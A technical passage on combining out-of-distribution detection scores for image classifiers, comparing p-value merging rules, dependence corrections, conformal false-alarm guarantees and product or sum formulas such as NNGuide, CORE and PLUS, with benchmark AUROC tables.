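Two inputs show how much the rules differ. Input A has p-values of 0.001 and 0.5, so it is very unusual on one score and average on the other. Input B has p-values of 0.1 and 0.1, so it is mildly unusual on both. The table gives their combined p-values if the scores are independent. A rule flags an input when the combined p-value is at most 0.05.

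| Rule | Input A | Input B | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.004 | 0.056 | A |
| Stouffer | 0.014 | 0.035 | A and B |
| Tippett | 0.002 | 0.19 | A |
| Simes | 0.002 | 0.10 | A |
| Wilkinson (largest p-value) | 0.25 | 0.01 | B |
| Edgington (sum of p-values) | 0.13 | 0.02 | B |
| Pearson (product of 1 − pᵢ) | 0.15 | 0.019 | B |

Fisher's statistic is 15.2 for A and 9.21 for B. The threshold is 9.49, so A raises an alarm and B, just below it, does not. Two equal p-values raise an alarm only if each is 0.093 or lower.

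Pearson's rule gives the same region as the independent copula, because 1 − pᵢ is the rank. The region starts where the product of the ranks is about 0.70. The product is 0.50 for A and 0.81 for B, so only B falls in the region.

### Which rule suits which OOD inputs?

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, start from Allan Birnbaum's 1954 result that any rule that is monotone in the p-values is the best possible one against some alternative. They then use the likelihood ratio to work out the alternatives against which each common rule is best.

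Fisher's rule is best when the p-values of OOD inputs have a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹ with a below 1, which rises steeply towards zero. Stouffer's rule is best when the scores are normal and OOD inputs shift all of them by the same amount, in which case it amounts to adding the scores. Tippett's rule is best when one p-value is surprisingly small and the others are spread evenly between that value and 1, but this assumption seems hard to justify in practice.

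That verdict seems too harsh for OOD detection. If only one score reacts to an OOD input and nobody knows which, the likelihood ratio is an average of k terms, one per score. When the reaction is strong, the term for the smallest p-value dominates, so Tippett's rule is close to the best rule. Rules of this type also did better in the simulations in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) when a departure was sparse. In those cases, Fisher-based rules had 4 to 29 percentage points less power than the corresponding Simes-based ones.

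Heard and Rubin-Delanchy also recommend, as a rule of thumb, Fisher's method for positive-valued data that become larger under the alternative. Dadalto and colleagues cite this rule in favour of Fisher's method because most OOD scores fit that description. But positivity alone can't justify the choice, because replacing a score s with exp(s) makes any score positive without changing its p-values. The choice depends on how the p-values of OOD inputs are distributed, which is unknown.

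### Correcting for dependence

The thresholds above assume independent p-values, but scores computed from the same image are rarely independent. Suppose a detector applies Fisher's rule to two copies of one score. The statistic is then −4 log p, which exceeds the threshold of 9.49 whenever p is below 0.093, so the false-alarm rate is 9.3% instead of 5%. With 14 copies, it is 23%.

Brown's correction, which Dadalto and colleagues use, replaces the chi-squared distribution by a stretched one. On ID data, it measures the mean E and the variance V of Fisher's statistic and treats the statistic as c times a chi-squared variable with k′ degrees of freedom:

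c = V / (2E) and k′ = 2E² / V

For two independent scores, E = 4 and V = 8, so c = 1 and k′ = 4, as before. For two copies of one score, E is still 4 but V is 16, so c = 2 and k′ = 2. The threshold rises from 9.49 to 11.98, and −4 log p exceeds 11.98 exactly when p is below 0.05. For scores that are dependent but not identical, the correction is an approximation.

Brown's correction changes the threshold but not the statistic, so the detector ranks inputs in the same order and its AUROC stays the same.

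Hartung's correction does the same for Stouffer's rule. With equal weights and an average correlation ρ between the normal values, it divides their sum by √(k + ρk(k − 1)) instead of √k. If ρ = 0.8, the combined p-value rises from 0.014 to 0.052 for A and from 0.035 to 0.088 for B, so neither input raises an alarm. This is reasonable for B, whose two p-values are largely redundant, but it ignores evidence that A is unusual, since scores that normally rise together rarely show such a mismatch.

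Another option is a merging rule that is valid however the p-values depend on each other. *MATCH* (2026) lists several: k times the smallest p-value (the Bonferroni rule), twice the median, or e ≈ 2.72 times the geometric mean. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) applies rules from this family to p-values from several layers of a language model. These rules can reduce detection power. For input A, the geometric-mean rule gives a combined p-value of 0.061, while Fisher's rule under independence gives 0.004. The two rules still rank inputs the same way, since both depend only on the product of the p-values.

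The simplest solution, which also works for copulas, is to set the final threshold on held-out ID data. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* notes that Fisher's statistic is valid when calibrated this way against its joint distribution. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) recommends the same for OOD detectors. On CIFAR-10, Tippett's formula, which assumes independence, gave nearly correct false-alarm rates for that paper's main detector, but the paper warns against assuming independence for new combinations.

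### Fourteen scores on ImageNet

Dadalto and colleagues merged all 14 of their scores for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The last column gives each method's largest shortfall, in percentage points, across the eight OOD datasets, measured against the best of the 14 single scores on each dataset.

| Method | Average | SSB-Hard | Textures | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
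| Fisher | 89.8 | 75.8 | 96.4 | 2.7 |
| Stouffer | 89.6 | 75.5 | 95.5 | 3.1 |
| Edgington | 89.3 | 75.2 | 94.4 | 4.0 |
| Pearson | 89.2 | 74.6 | 94.1 | 4.3 |
| Simes | 89.2 | 75.0 | 97.0 | 3.2 |
| Tippett | 88.5 | 74.8 | 97.2 | 3.4 |
| Wilkinson (largest p-value) | 86.5 | 68.7 | 93.1 | 9.5 |
| MaxCos, best single score on average | 88.4 | 69.6 | 98.4 | 8.6 |
| ReAct, second-best single score | 87.4 | 75.0 | 91.6 | 7.6 |

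Fisher's rule beats the best single score by 1.4 points on average. A plain mean of the standardized scores reaches 89.3%, half a point below Fisher's rule. The plain mean of the p-values (Edgington's rule) also reaches 89.3%, so the half point comes from Fisher's logarithm, which gives more weight to very small p-values, and not from the conversion to p-values.

Converting scores to p-values matters more when the detector uses only one of the 14 scores for each input, the one that most strongly indicates that the input is out-of-distribution, than when it averages them. Using only that score gives 87.4% with standardized scores and 88.5% with p-values. The scores must be on a common scale to be compared directly, whereas averaging partly cancels the differences in the shapes of their distributions.

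Combining scores helps mainly by avoiding large failures on individual datasets. Each of the 14 single scores falls at least 7.6 points short of the best one on some dataset, while Fisher's rule never falls more than 2.7 points short. Tippett's rule has almost the same average as MaxCos, but its largest shortfall is less than half as big. The exception is the rule based on the largest p-value, which detects an input only if all 14 scores detect it and so misses any input that even one score misses.

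How the rules rank can change with the task. Dadalto and colleagues also tested small groups of images by comparing the distribution of their merged scores with that of 1,000 ID images. For groups of three images from new classes, the AUROC was 95.7% with Fisher's rule, 95.5% with MaxCos, and 81.5% with Tippett's rule.

### How false alarms accumulate

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks inputs, but using the detector also requires a threshold. As the voting table showed, an "any" vote produces more false alarms as the number of scores grows.

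A detector with 12 scores, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, might flag an input if any one score flags it. If the scores are independent, an ID input passes all 12 tests with probability 0.95¹² = 0.54, so the detector wrongly flags 46% of ID inputs. If the scores are copies of each other, the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. In the worst case, when no two scores raise a false alarm on the same input, it is 60%.

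*Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (Ali, 2026) filters tabular data with three detectors, each calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate, and accepts a record only if all three accept it. Ali notes that each detector has its own false-alarm control but that no guarantee covers the three together. The detectors flagged 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4% of real census records with a favourable label. The whole filter's false-alarm rate on these records is therefore between 7.1% and 17.9%, depending on how much the detectors' false alarms overlap.

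The Bonferroni rule prevents this by dividing the target false-alarm rate by the number of scores. With 12 scores and a 5% target, each score gets a false-alarm rate of 0.42%. The total can't exceed 5%, however the scores depend on each other, but flagging an input on any one score now takes much stronger evidence.

### Conformal p-values

Even for a single score, the p-value is only an estimate, because the calibration set is finite. The conformal p-value makes a small correction. For a calibration set of n inputs, it is

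p̂(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs scoring at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

The extra 1 counts the new input. If x is ID, it and the calibration inputs are n + 1 draws from the same distribution, so x's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The probability that p̂ is at most t is therefore at most t, whatever the distribution of the score. The extra 1 also keeps p̂ above zero, which Fisher's rule requires because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

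This guarantee is an average over the calibration sets that one might have drawn. The false-alarm rate a user gets with one particular set can be higher. With a 5% target, the rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points for sets of 100 inputs and 0.3 points for sets of 5,000.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that sharing a calibration set makes the p-values of different test inputs dependent, which makes Fisher's rule invalid for merging them. The paper offers adjusted p-values that are valid for the particular calibration set used. Magesh and colleagues point out that these do not solve the problem of combining scores, because several scores of one input also depend on each other through that input.

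### A guarantee for any dependence

The procedure of Magesh and colleagues allows for both kinds of dependence. It takes K scores, a target false-alarm rate α and a safety margin ε > 0, and works in four steps:

1. Compute the conformal p-value of the new input for each score.
2. Sort the p-values from low to high: p̂₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p̂₍K₎.
3. Compute C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).
4. Declare the input OOD if p̂₍ᵢ₎ ≤ αi / (CK) for at least one i.

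Without C, this test would be Simes' rule. With two scores, a target false-alarm rate of 5% and ε = 1, C is 3, so the limits are 0.0083 for the smaller p-value and 0.0167 for the larger. Under these limits, input A raises an alarm and input B does not.

The harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K in step 3 makes the rule valid under any dependence. The proof divides the blame for each false alarm. If an ID input sets off an alarm with exactly ℓ p-values at or below the ℓ-th limit, each of them gets a share of 1/ℓ. A p-value between limits j − 1 and j can take part only in alarms with ℓ ≥ j, so its share is at most 1/j. With exact p-values, each score falls into each such band with probability α / (CK). Adding up the shares over all scores and bands gives

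false-alarm rate ≤ K × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) × α / (CK) = α / (1 + ε)

The factor 1 + ε leaves room for errors in the estimated p-values. By the theorem, if the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set. A user can therefore be confident that the bound holds for their own calibration set, which the average guarantee does not allow.

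In the published version, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues compared the measured false-alarm rates with this bound for two networks and two ID datasets. The rates were below the bound in all four cases, slightly for a ResNet trained on house numbers and well below for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

### The cost of the guarantee

With 11 scores, the harmonic sum is 3.02. For a 1% target and ε = 1, C is 6.04, and the limit for the smallest p-value is

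0.01 / (6.04 × 11) = 0.00015

Magesh and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/5,001, or 0.00020. This is above the limit for the smallest p-value in this setting, so no single score can raise an alarm alone, however extreme it is. The limit for the second-smallest p-value is 0.00030, so two scores can raise an alarm together, but only if both exceed every calibration value.

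This undermines the main reason for using such a rule, which is that one very unusual score should be enough to flag an image. A Bonferroni rule with the same margin is valid under any dependence between the scores, and it would set the limit at 0.00045 for every score, which 5,000 calibration images can reach. The procedure of Magesh and colleagues is more permissive than the Bonferroni rule only when at least four of the 11 scores are low together.

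The theorem also applies only if the calibration set is large enough. For 11 scores, a 1% false-alarm target, ε = 1 and 90% confidence, it needs about 106,000 inputs. For a 10% target, the rate at which they report detection, it needs about 10,600. A larger ε reduces the number of inputs needed but makes the limits stricter. With ε = 3, their 5,000 images are enough for a 10% target.

At that 10% rate, with the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the combination detected between 95% and 98% of the OOD images on each of four datasets, while energy alone detected between 42% and 97%.

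### Merging first and calibrating once

A detector can avoid most of this penalty by merging the scores first and computing one conformal p-value for the result, as *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) does. Because the merged score is a single number, the guarantee needs no harmonic sum and holds however the original scores depend on each other. This approach does require a second ID set that was not used to design the merged score.

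Lowering the cut-off for the p-value makes the guarantee hold for the particular calibration set. For a 5% false-alarm target and 90% confidence, the cut-off is about 2.0% with 100 calibration inputs, 4.1% with 1,000 and 4.7% with 10,000. For a 1% target and 5,000 calibration inputs, it is 0.8%, so an input raises an alarm if no more than 40 of those 5,000 have a merged score at least as high as its own. This limit of 40 is the same for 11 scores as for two.

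Their scores come from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to different images. An existing detector, CSI, computes three scores: the similarity to the closest training image, the length of the feature vector, and a logit for the image's rotation. It computes each score for four rotations of the image and merges the resulting 12 scores with a hand-designed formula.

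Reehorst and Schniter replace that formula with a likelihood-ratio test. They convert each p-value to a normal value zᵢ, as Stouffer does, and assume that OOD inputs raise the mean of every zᵢ by some unknown amount of at least 0.25. For each input, the test uses the amounts that fit it best. The merged score is Σ g(zᵢ), where

g(z) = z²/2 if z > 0.25, and g(z) = 0.25z − 0.03 otherwise.

A high value's contribution grows with its square, while a low value subtracts little. Values of 2 and −2 cancel in Stouffer's sum, but here they contribute 2 and −0.53, so a normal-looking score only slightly weakens an alarm from another score. The test flags input A but not input B. Its model treats the scores as independent, though Reehorst and Schniter do not expect them to be. Dependence between the scores can make the ranking worse, but it doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee.

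At a 5% false-alarm rate, the new test raised CSI's average detection rate from 80.4% to 81.6% with CIFAR-10 as ID data, and from 75.0% to 84.7% with house numbers as ID data. A further comparison tested merging rules on a larger set of 24 scores, some of which use class labels. The last column of the table gives the average over ten runs, each treating a different CIFAR-10 class as OOD and the other nine as ID. All figures are percentages.

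| Rule | CIFAR-10 against other datasets: AUROC | Same: detection at 5% false alarms | One class left out: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test | 96.8 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
| Fisher | 96.7 | 86.2 | 81.5 |
| Stouffer | 96.7 | 86.3 | 81.8 |
| Simes | 95.6 | 80.1 | 81.7 |
| Bonferroni | 95.5 | 79.2 | 81.6 |

The first three rules add up evidence from all the scores, and their results are almost equal in the first two columns. Simes and Bonferroni depend mostly on the smallest p-values and detect 6 to 7 points less. This suggests that many of the 24 scores changed together on the other datasets.

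More scores did not always help. When one class was left out, merging the four rotated versions of the best score gave an AUROC of 84.5%, two points more than merging all 24 scores. The other 20 scores were much weaker on this task.

### What the guarantees do not cover

A false-alarm guarantee limits the share of ID inputs that are flagged, not the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate receives 1,000 ID inputs and 10 OOD inputs. It flags about 50 of the ID inputs, so even if it catches all 10 OOD inputs, about five in six alarms are false. *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu, 2025) instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false, over a stream of inputs. The method requires no assumption about how the p-values depend on each other.

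None of these guarantees covers the fraction of out-of-distribution inputs that a detector catches. A detector that ignores the image and flags 1% of inputs at random meets a 1% false-alarm guarantee.

The guarantees also assume that future ID inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Magesh and colleagues took their calibration images from the training data. If the network was also trained on those images, they may score as more typical than new ID images, and the theorem does not strictly apply.

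The ID population can also change after calibration. If a new camera raises a normally distributed score by half a standard deviation on familiar objects, a 5% false-alarm rate becomes 12.6%. A change in the mix of classes can also raise the rate, because the guaranteed rate is an average over all ID inputs. Suppose nine of ten equally common classes have a false-alarm rate of 3% and the tenth has 23%, which gives 5% overall. If the tenth class grows to half of all inputs, the overall rate rises to 13%, even though the rate within each class is unchanged.

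## Is it enough to add or multiply the scores?

The simplest combined detectors merge a few chosen scores, often two, with a fixed formula. The formula sets the shape of the region in advance, so there is no region to fit. Adding two scores gives a straight boundary, while multiplying them gives a curved one that becomes straight on logarithmic axes, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

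The effect of multiplying scores depends on whether a high score means ID or OOD. As with p-values and ranks, multiplying confidences (high for ID) resembles the "any" rule, and multiplying OOD scores resembles the "all" rule. The products below are all products of confidences.

The table gives six formulas as OOD scores. E is the energy, and std(·) marks a score standardized on ID data.

| Method | OOD score | Signals it joins |
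|---|---|---|
| NNGuide | E · g | Energy, and similarity g to the nearest training features |
| ComboOOD | √n log d + M²/2 | Neighbour distance d and Mahalanobis distance M, with n features |
| CORE | std(E) − std(c) | Energy, and a cosine c for the part of the features that the predicted class's logit ignores |
| Multi-Method Ensemble | −exp(−E′ − V) · B · P · A · N | Six signals, explained below |
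| Markov logic | −R · p | Total weight R of the logical rules that the input satisfies, and the p-value p of another detector |
| PLUS | std(s) + 0.5 std(u) | Any existing score s, and a distance u within a small subspace for the predicted class |

### A product has hidden weights

Park, Jung and Teoh introduced NNGuide in 2023. The neighbour similarity scales the classifier's confidence, so a picture with high logits but no close neighbours loses much of that confidence. In *CORE*, Yang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with eight OOD datasets. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, used five OOD datasets and other trained networks. These are the average AUROCs, in per cent:

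| Test | Network | Energy | K-nearest-neighbour | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 73.0 | 85.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 79.3 | 44.8 | 80.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Swin-B | 84.0 | 83.6 | 88.8 |
| Shin and Kim | ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 81.6 | 87.8 |
| Shin and Kim | ViT-B/16 | 72.4 | 84.0 | 67.5 |
| Shin and Kim | Swin-T | 78.1 | 82.1 | 73.1 |

NNGuide beats both of its component scores in four rows and loses to both in the other two. One possible reason is that its ranking depends on a constant added to every logit, which training does not determine. Suppose input A has energy −10 and similarity 0.8, and input B has energy −12 and similarity 0.6. The products are −8 and −7.2, so B looks more unusual. Lowering every logit by 5 changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the ranking by energy, but the products become −4 and −4.2, so A now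 looks more unusual. Two equally accurate classifiers can therefore give the neighbour term very different influence on the ranking.

Sums have a similar problem when the scores keep their original units. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) adds its two terms without chosen weights so that the user doesn't have to make an ad hoc choice, but the factor √n still acts as a weight. With 512 features, doubling the neighbour distance raises the score as much as adding 31 to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

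Standardizing the scores makes the weights explicit. CORE's average AUROC fell from 84.9% to 82.1% without standardization, and was 84.7% when each score was rescaled by its minimum and maximum instead. Equal weights were also a safe choice, since the average stayed at 84.1% or higher for any energy weight between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest of the weight on the cosine.

### Does a product separate at least as well as its best factor?

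Rakotoarivony's Multi-Method Ensemble multiplies more signals than any other method in the table. E′ is the energy after SCALE rescales the features, and V is ViM. B measures the distance to the decision boundaries, and P is based on the error in reconstructing the features from their principal components. A is 2 if the largest logit and the nearest class mean pick the same class, and 1 otherwise. N measures how clearly one class mean is the nearest. Before computing V, B and P, the method reshapes the features with VRA, which suppresses low activations and clips high ones.

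The argument for multiplying is a proposition about the gap between mean confidences,

V(S) = E_ID[S] − E_OOD[S]

where E_ID and E_OOD are averages over ID and OOD inputs. The proposition assumes that each confidence is at least as high on average for ID inputs, and that the covariance of any two confidences is at least as large on ID data as on OOD data. It concludes that the gap of the product is at least as large as the largest gap of any factor. For two positive confidences, the proof has three steps:

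1. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance. By the covariance assumption, V(S₁S₂) ≥ E_ID[S₁] E_ID[S₂] − E_OOD[S₁] E_OOD[S₂].
2. Replacing E_ID[S₂] by the smaller E_OOD[S₂] gives V(S₁S₂) ≥ V(S₁) E_OOD[S₂].
3. If E_OOD[S₂] is below 1, multiply S₂ by a constant that brings it to at least 1. Then V(S₁S₂) ≥ V(S₁), and the same argument works for S₂.

Because of its last step, the result is weak evidence about detection. Multiplying a confidence by 10 makes its gap ten times as large but keeps every input's rank. The ID and OOD values therefore overlap exactly as before, and AUROC, which depends on that overlap, stays the same.

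The proposition's assumptions can hold even when one of the scores is pure noise. Suppose S₁ is 3 for every ID input and 2 for every OOD input, which gives an AUROC of 100%. Let S₂ be 1 or 3 with equal probability, independently of everything else. Its mean is 2 in both groups, and its covariance with S₁ is zero in both. The product is 3 or 9 for ID inputs and 2 or 6 for OOD inputs. The gap between the means doubles from 1 to 2, as the proposition allows. But the AUROC falls to 75%, because an OOD input with a product of 6 now scores higher than an ID input with a product of 3.

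The case for the product therefore rests on experiments, which favour it on average. For each network, the table compares the ensemble with the best other detector that Rakotoarivony reports.

| Network and ID dataset | Best other detector | Its AUROC | Its FPR95 | Ensemble AUROC | Ensemble FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ImageNet | ASH | 92.9 | 33.2 | 94.1 | 27.6 |
| ViT, ImageNet | VRA with energy | 94.2 | 27.1 | 94.3 | 26.1 |
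| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | ViM | 96.6 | 16.5 | 96.9 | 15.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | ViM | 91.0 | 38.4 | 92.5 | 29.0 |

The gains are large in two rows and small in the other two. On individual datasets, the product can do worse than one of its factors. For example, with the ViT, the energy after SCALE reached an AUROC of 90.1% on Places, compared with 89.7% for the whole ensemble.

More factors did not help either. Multiplying in GEN lowered the ViT's average AUROC from 94.3% to 93.7% and raised its FPR95 from 26.1% to 29.8%. Rakotoarivony suggests that functions that add no new information may break the covariance assumption. However, GEN had passed the covariance check with two scores already in the product, ViM and the boundary distance. Another possible explanation is that a factor can hurt the ranking without breaking any assumption, as in the noise example.

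### Multiplying by a check on meaning

Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, multiply two very different signals. The first comes from a Markov logic network, which is a set of weighted logical rules. For traffic signs, one rule is that a stop sign must be red and octagonal. Separate neural networks predict the class, colour and shape, and the detector adds up the weights of the rules that these predictions satisfy. It multiplies this total by the p-value of an ordinary OOD score, so either a broken rule or a rare score can make an input look unusual. This works only if the total is positive. Some learned weights can be negative, and if the total falls below zero, a smaller p-value makes the input look more normal.

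On the traffic signs, the rules alone had an AUROC of 86.2%. Multiplying their score by a detector's score gave a higher AUROC than either score alone for all eight detectors tested. AUROC rose from 99.2% to 99.7% for the Mahalanobis distance, and from 99.8% to 99.9% for an ensemble of classifiers.

The second test used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with labels such as "young" and "wearing lipstick". Nobody had ready-made rules for it, so a search chose five from 702 candidates, using pictures of textures as OOD examples. These are the AUROCs, in per cent:

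| Detector | Alone | Rules alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 95.1 | 84.1 | 96.0 |
| ViM | 84.9 | 84.1 | 91.8 |
| Ensemble of classifiers | 83.4 | 84.1 | 90.4 |
| Energy | 45.2 | 84.1 | 73.9 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.7 | 84.1 | 60.7 |

The product improves on every detector, which is the comparison Kirchheim and Ortmeier emphasise. But it does worse than the rules alone for five detectors, including energy and softmax. All five were below 50% on their own, so their p-values tended to be lower for faces than for OOD pictures. A fixed product cannot leave out such a factor.

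### Do scores from the same features fail together?

CORE starts from an objection to NNGuide and ComboOOD. Yang and colleagues argue that both methods take their two signals from the same feature vector, so when that vector is a poor guide, both signals deteriorate together. CORE instead splits the features into two perpendicular parts. If w is the row of the weight matrix for the predicted class, then

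z = z∥ + z⊥, with z∥ = (wᵀz / ‖w‖²) w

The parallel part z∥ determines the predicted class's logit (up to a constant), and the residual z⊥ has no effect on it. Training images of one class tend to have residuals that point in a similar direction. CORE stores the mean direction for each class and computes the cosine c between the input's residual and the mean direction of its predicted class. A low cosine means that the input's residual is poorly aligned with the direction typical of that class. CORE then adds this signal to the energy.

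However, perpendicular parts can still vary together. If every feature vector has the form (t, t), the parts along the two axes are perpendicular, but the two coordinates are always equal. The energy also depends on the residual as well as z∥, because the residual affects the other classes' logits. In the earlier three-feature example, raising z₂ from 1 to 2 at input A leaves f₁ at 10 but raises f₂ from 6 to 8, which changes the energy from −10.02 to −10.13. The change is small in this example because one logit dominates.

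We therefore need to measure whether the two signals are independent enough to help. The table shows their correlation on ID data, along with the AUROCs of each signal and of their sum.

| Network and ID dataset | Correlation | Energy | Cosine | Sum | Gain over the better signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 1.8 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 3.6 |
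| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.32 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.07 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 2.0 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.06 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 2.5 |

The sum beats each signal alone every time, which is good evidence for CORE as a detector. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because the largest gain comes from the WideResNet, whose two signals are the most correlated, and the smallest comes from a network whose signals are almost uncorrelated. The WideResNet may gain most because its two signals are nearly equal in strength.

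Yang and colleagues also describe the sum as an "or" rule, in which either anomaly is enough for an alarm, although a very normal score can cancel a very unusual one, as in Stouffer's sum. They tried a smoothed minimum of the two confidences, which is closer to a true "or", and it averaged 83.8%, about one point below the sum. Taking the maximum confidence, which requires both signals to look unusual, gave 82.7%. The sum is a compromise between these two rules and worked best of the three here.

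### How the rivals fare in CORE's own tests

The objection fits ComboOOD poorly. Rajasekaran and colleagues report that it works best when its two distances use different features. The neighbour distance uses the last feature layer, scaled to length 1. The Mahalanobis distance uses the smallest and largest values entering each activation layer, which gives 2r numbers for a network with r such layers. These numbers retain information about magnitude and earlier layers that the scaled features lose. On CIFAR-10, this version reached a near-OOD AUROC of 91.1%, compared with 90.6% for the neighbour distance alone.

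The measurements in *CORE* don't show the two distances failing together either. On ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis part had an AUROC of 50% and a correlation of −0.06 with the neighbour part. On the ViT, the neighbour part failed instead, with an AUROC of 36%. ComboOOD reached 97.9% on house numbers with that same ResNet-18, compared with 85.8% for neighbour distance alone. Adding a chance-level, nearly uncorrelated signal to the neighbour distance can hardly raise the score by 12 points, so the Mahalanobis part that Yang and colleagues analysed may not be the one that produced ComboOOD's result.

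ComboOOD's poor ImageNet results have a simpler cause, the same shortage of calibration images that hurt the neighbour search alone. With the full training set, CORE's lead shrinks on all three networks:

| Network | CORE, 1% of images | ComboOOD, 1% | CORE, all images | ComboOOD, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 87.5 | 82.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 85.1 | 83.7 |
| Swin-B | 90.7 | 81.7 | 91.0 | 89.9 |

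On the two CIFAR-100 networks, where both methods had all the training images, ComboOOD led by 5.6 and 4.3 points. Averaged over all five settings with full training data, ComboOOD scores 85.8% and CORE scores 85.3%. CORE's advantages are that it needs very little data and almost no computing time.

The objection has more support for NNGuide, whose two signals had a correlation of 0.75 on ResNet-18 with house numbers as OOD data. But that figure probably pools ID and OOD inputs, which inflates it. CORE's own signals, for example, have a correlation of 0.30 in the same plot but only 0.08 on ID data. NNGuide also slightly beat energy alone on the ViT, even though the neighbour distance did worse than guessing there.

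Kirchheim and Ortmeier provide the best evidence that sharing features can hurt. They repeated the traffic-sign test with one shared network whose features were used to predict class, colour and shape. The rules alone dropped from 86.2% to 53.6%, presumably because a network that misclassifies a strange picture as a stop sign also tends to classify it as red and octagonal. The product reached 98.9%, slightly below the 99.1% of the ensemble alone, although it had beaten the ensemble when the networks were separate.

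### Adding half of a near-OOD signal

Shin and Kim's method, PLUS, adds a near-OOD signal to any existing score. The signal and the score come from the same features, but the method still gets consistent gains. PLUS first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few of 6,144 learned directions. For each class, it keeps the 16 directions that are most active on that class's training images. The signal u is the squared Mahalanobis distance between an input and its predicted class, computed in that class's 16 directions with its own covariance matrix.

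They tested 18 detectors on seven ImageNet networks, always with the weight 0.5, which they fixed in advance. Near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. The results for five detectors on ViT-B/16 show how the effect on far-OOD data differs:

| Existing score | Near-OOD, alone | Near-OOD, with PLUS | Far-OOD, alone | Far-OOD, with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 62.4 | 73.3 | 79.0 | 85.9 |
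| K-nearest-neighbour | 73.9 | 78.6 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| ViM | 77.0 | 79.9 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.0 | 81.5 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Mahalanobis on length-1 features | 79.9 | 81.1 | 93.3 | 92.3 |

Weak scores improve on both near-OOD and far-OOD data, while the strongest far-OOD score improves on near-OOD data but gets worse on far-OOD data. The average for Mahalanobis on length-1 features falls from 87.9% to 87.8% over all five OOD datasets. Most of the losses are on Textures, where half of the 18 detectors get worse on this network, by up to 1.75 points. On the two standard transformers, u alone reaches only about 74% to 78% on Textures, because a close-up of a pattern deviates little along the directions typical of its predicted class.

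The Gaussian model from earlier shows how adding a signal that is well above chance can still make the combined score worse. If the existing score shifts by 2 standard deviations on OOD inputs, its AUROC is 92%. When u is independent of that score, adding 0.5u helps only if u's own AUROC exceeds 63%. When the two have a correlation of 0.8, it helps only if u's AUROC is at least 89%. Shin and Kim report rank correlations of up to 0.83 between u and the existing scores.

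To test whether any second score could produce such gains, the researchers replaced u with one of six strong existing detectors at the same weight. On ViT-B/16, the average near-OOD gain was 3.9 points with an existing detector and 6.5 with u. On a Wide-ResNet, the two gains differed by only 0.2 points. Adding u to a pair of existing detectors raised near-OOD AUROC in all 714 cases.

### Choosing the weight without OOD data

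The best weight depends on the OOD inputs, but a fixed formula uses the same weight for all of them. When Shin and Kim varied the weight of u when combining it with the Mahalanobis score, far-OOD performance typically peaked near 0.25. Near-OOD performance levelled off around 0.5 on two transformers but kept rising on ResNet-50. They kept the weight at 0.5 because choosing it from these results would have meant tuning on OOD data.

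*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) adds two standardized scores from a diffusion model, using a weight chosen from ID data alone. The scores are the model's error in reconstructing an image and the sensitivity of its internal features to small changes in the input. The sum beat the strongest earlier detector by about 6 points of average AUROC. But the paper also proves that reconstruction error can be lower on average for OOD images than for ID images if the OOD images are easy enough to denoise. In that case, any positive weight on the error moves the combined score in the wrong direction, and this can't be detected from the ID data.

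*TriScore* (2026) lets the weights vary from input to input. It standardizes three scores and gives more weight to whichever is most unusual for the current input. This moves the region from a straight boundary towards the "any" rule and keeps two normal-looking scores from diluting a strong signal in the third. But the weighting also favors a score that is high by chance on an ID input, so the threshold has to rise to keep the false-alarm rate fixed.

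## Which scores should be combined, and how much is gained?

A fixed formula specifies which scores to use, but a user who starts from a library of scores has to choose them, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. The 28 scores that Novello and colleagues tested form 378 pairs, 3,276 triples, 20,475 sets of four, and about 268 million sets in total.

Testing one set of scores takes little compute, because each score needs calculating only once per image. Getting the data is harder, because comparing detection rates requires OOD images or a substitute for them.

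### Three searches

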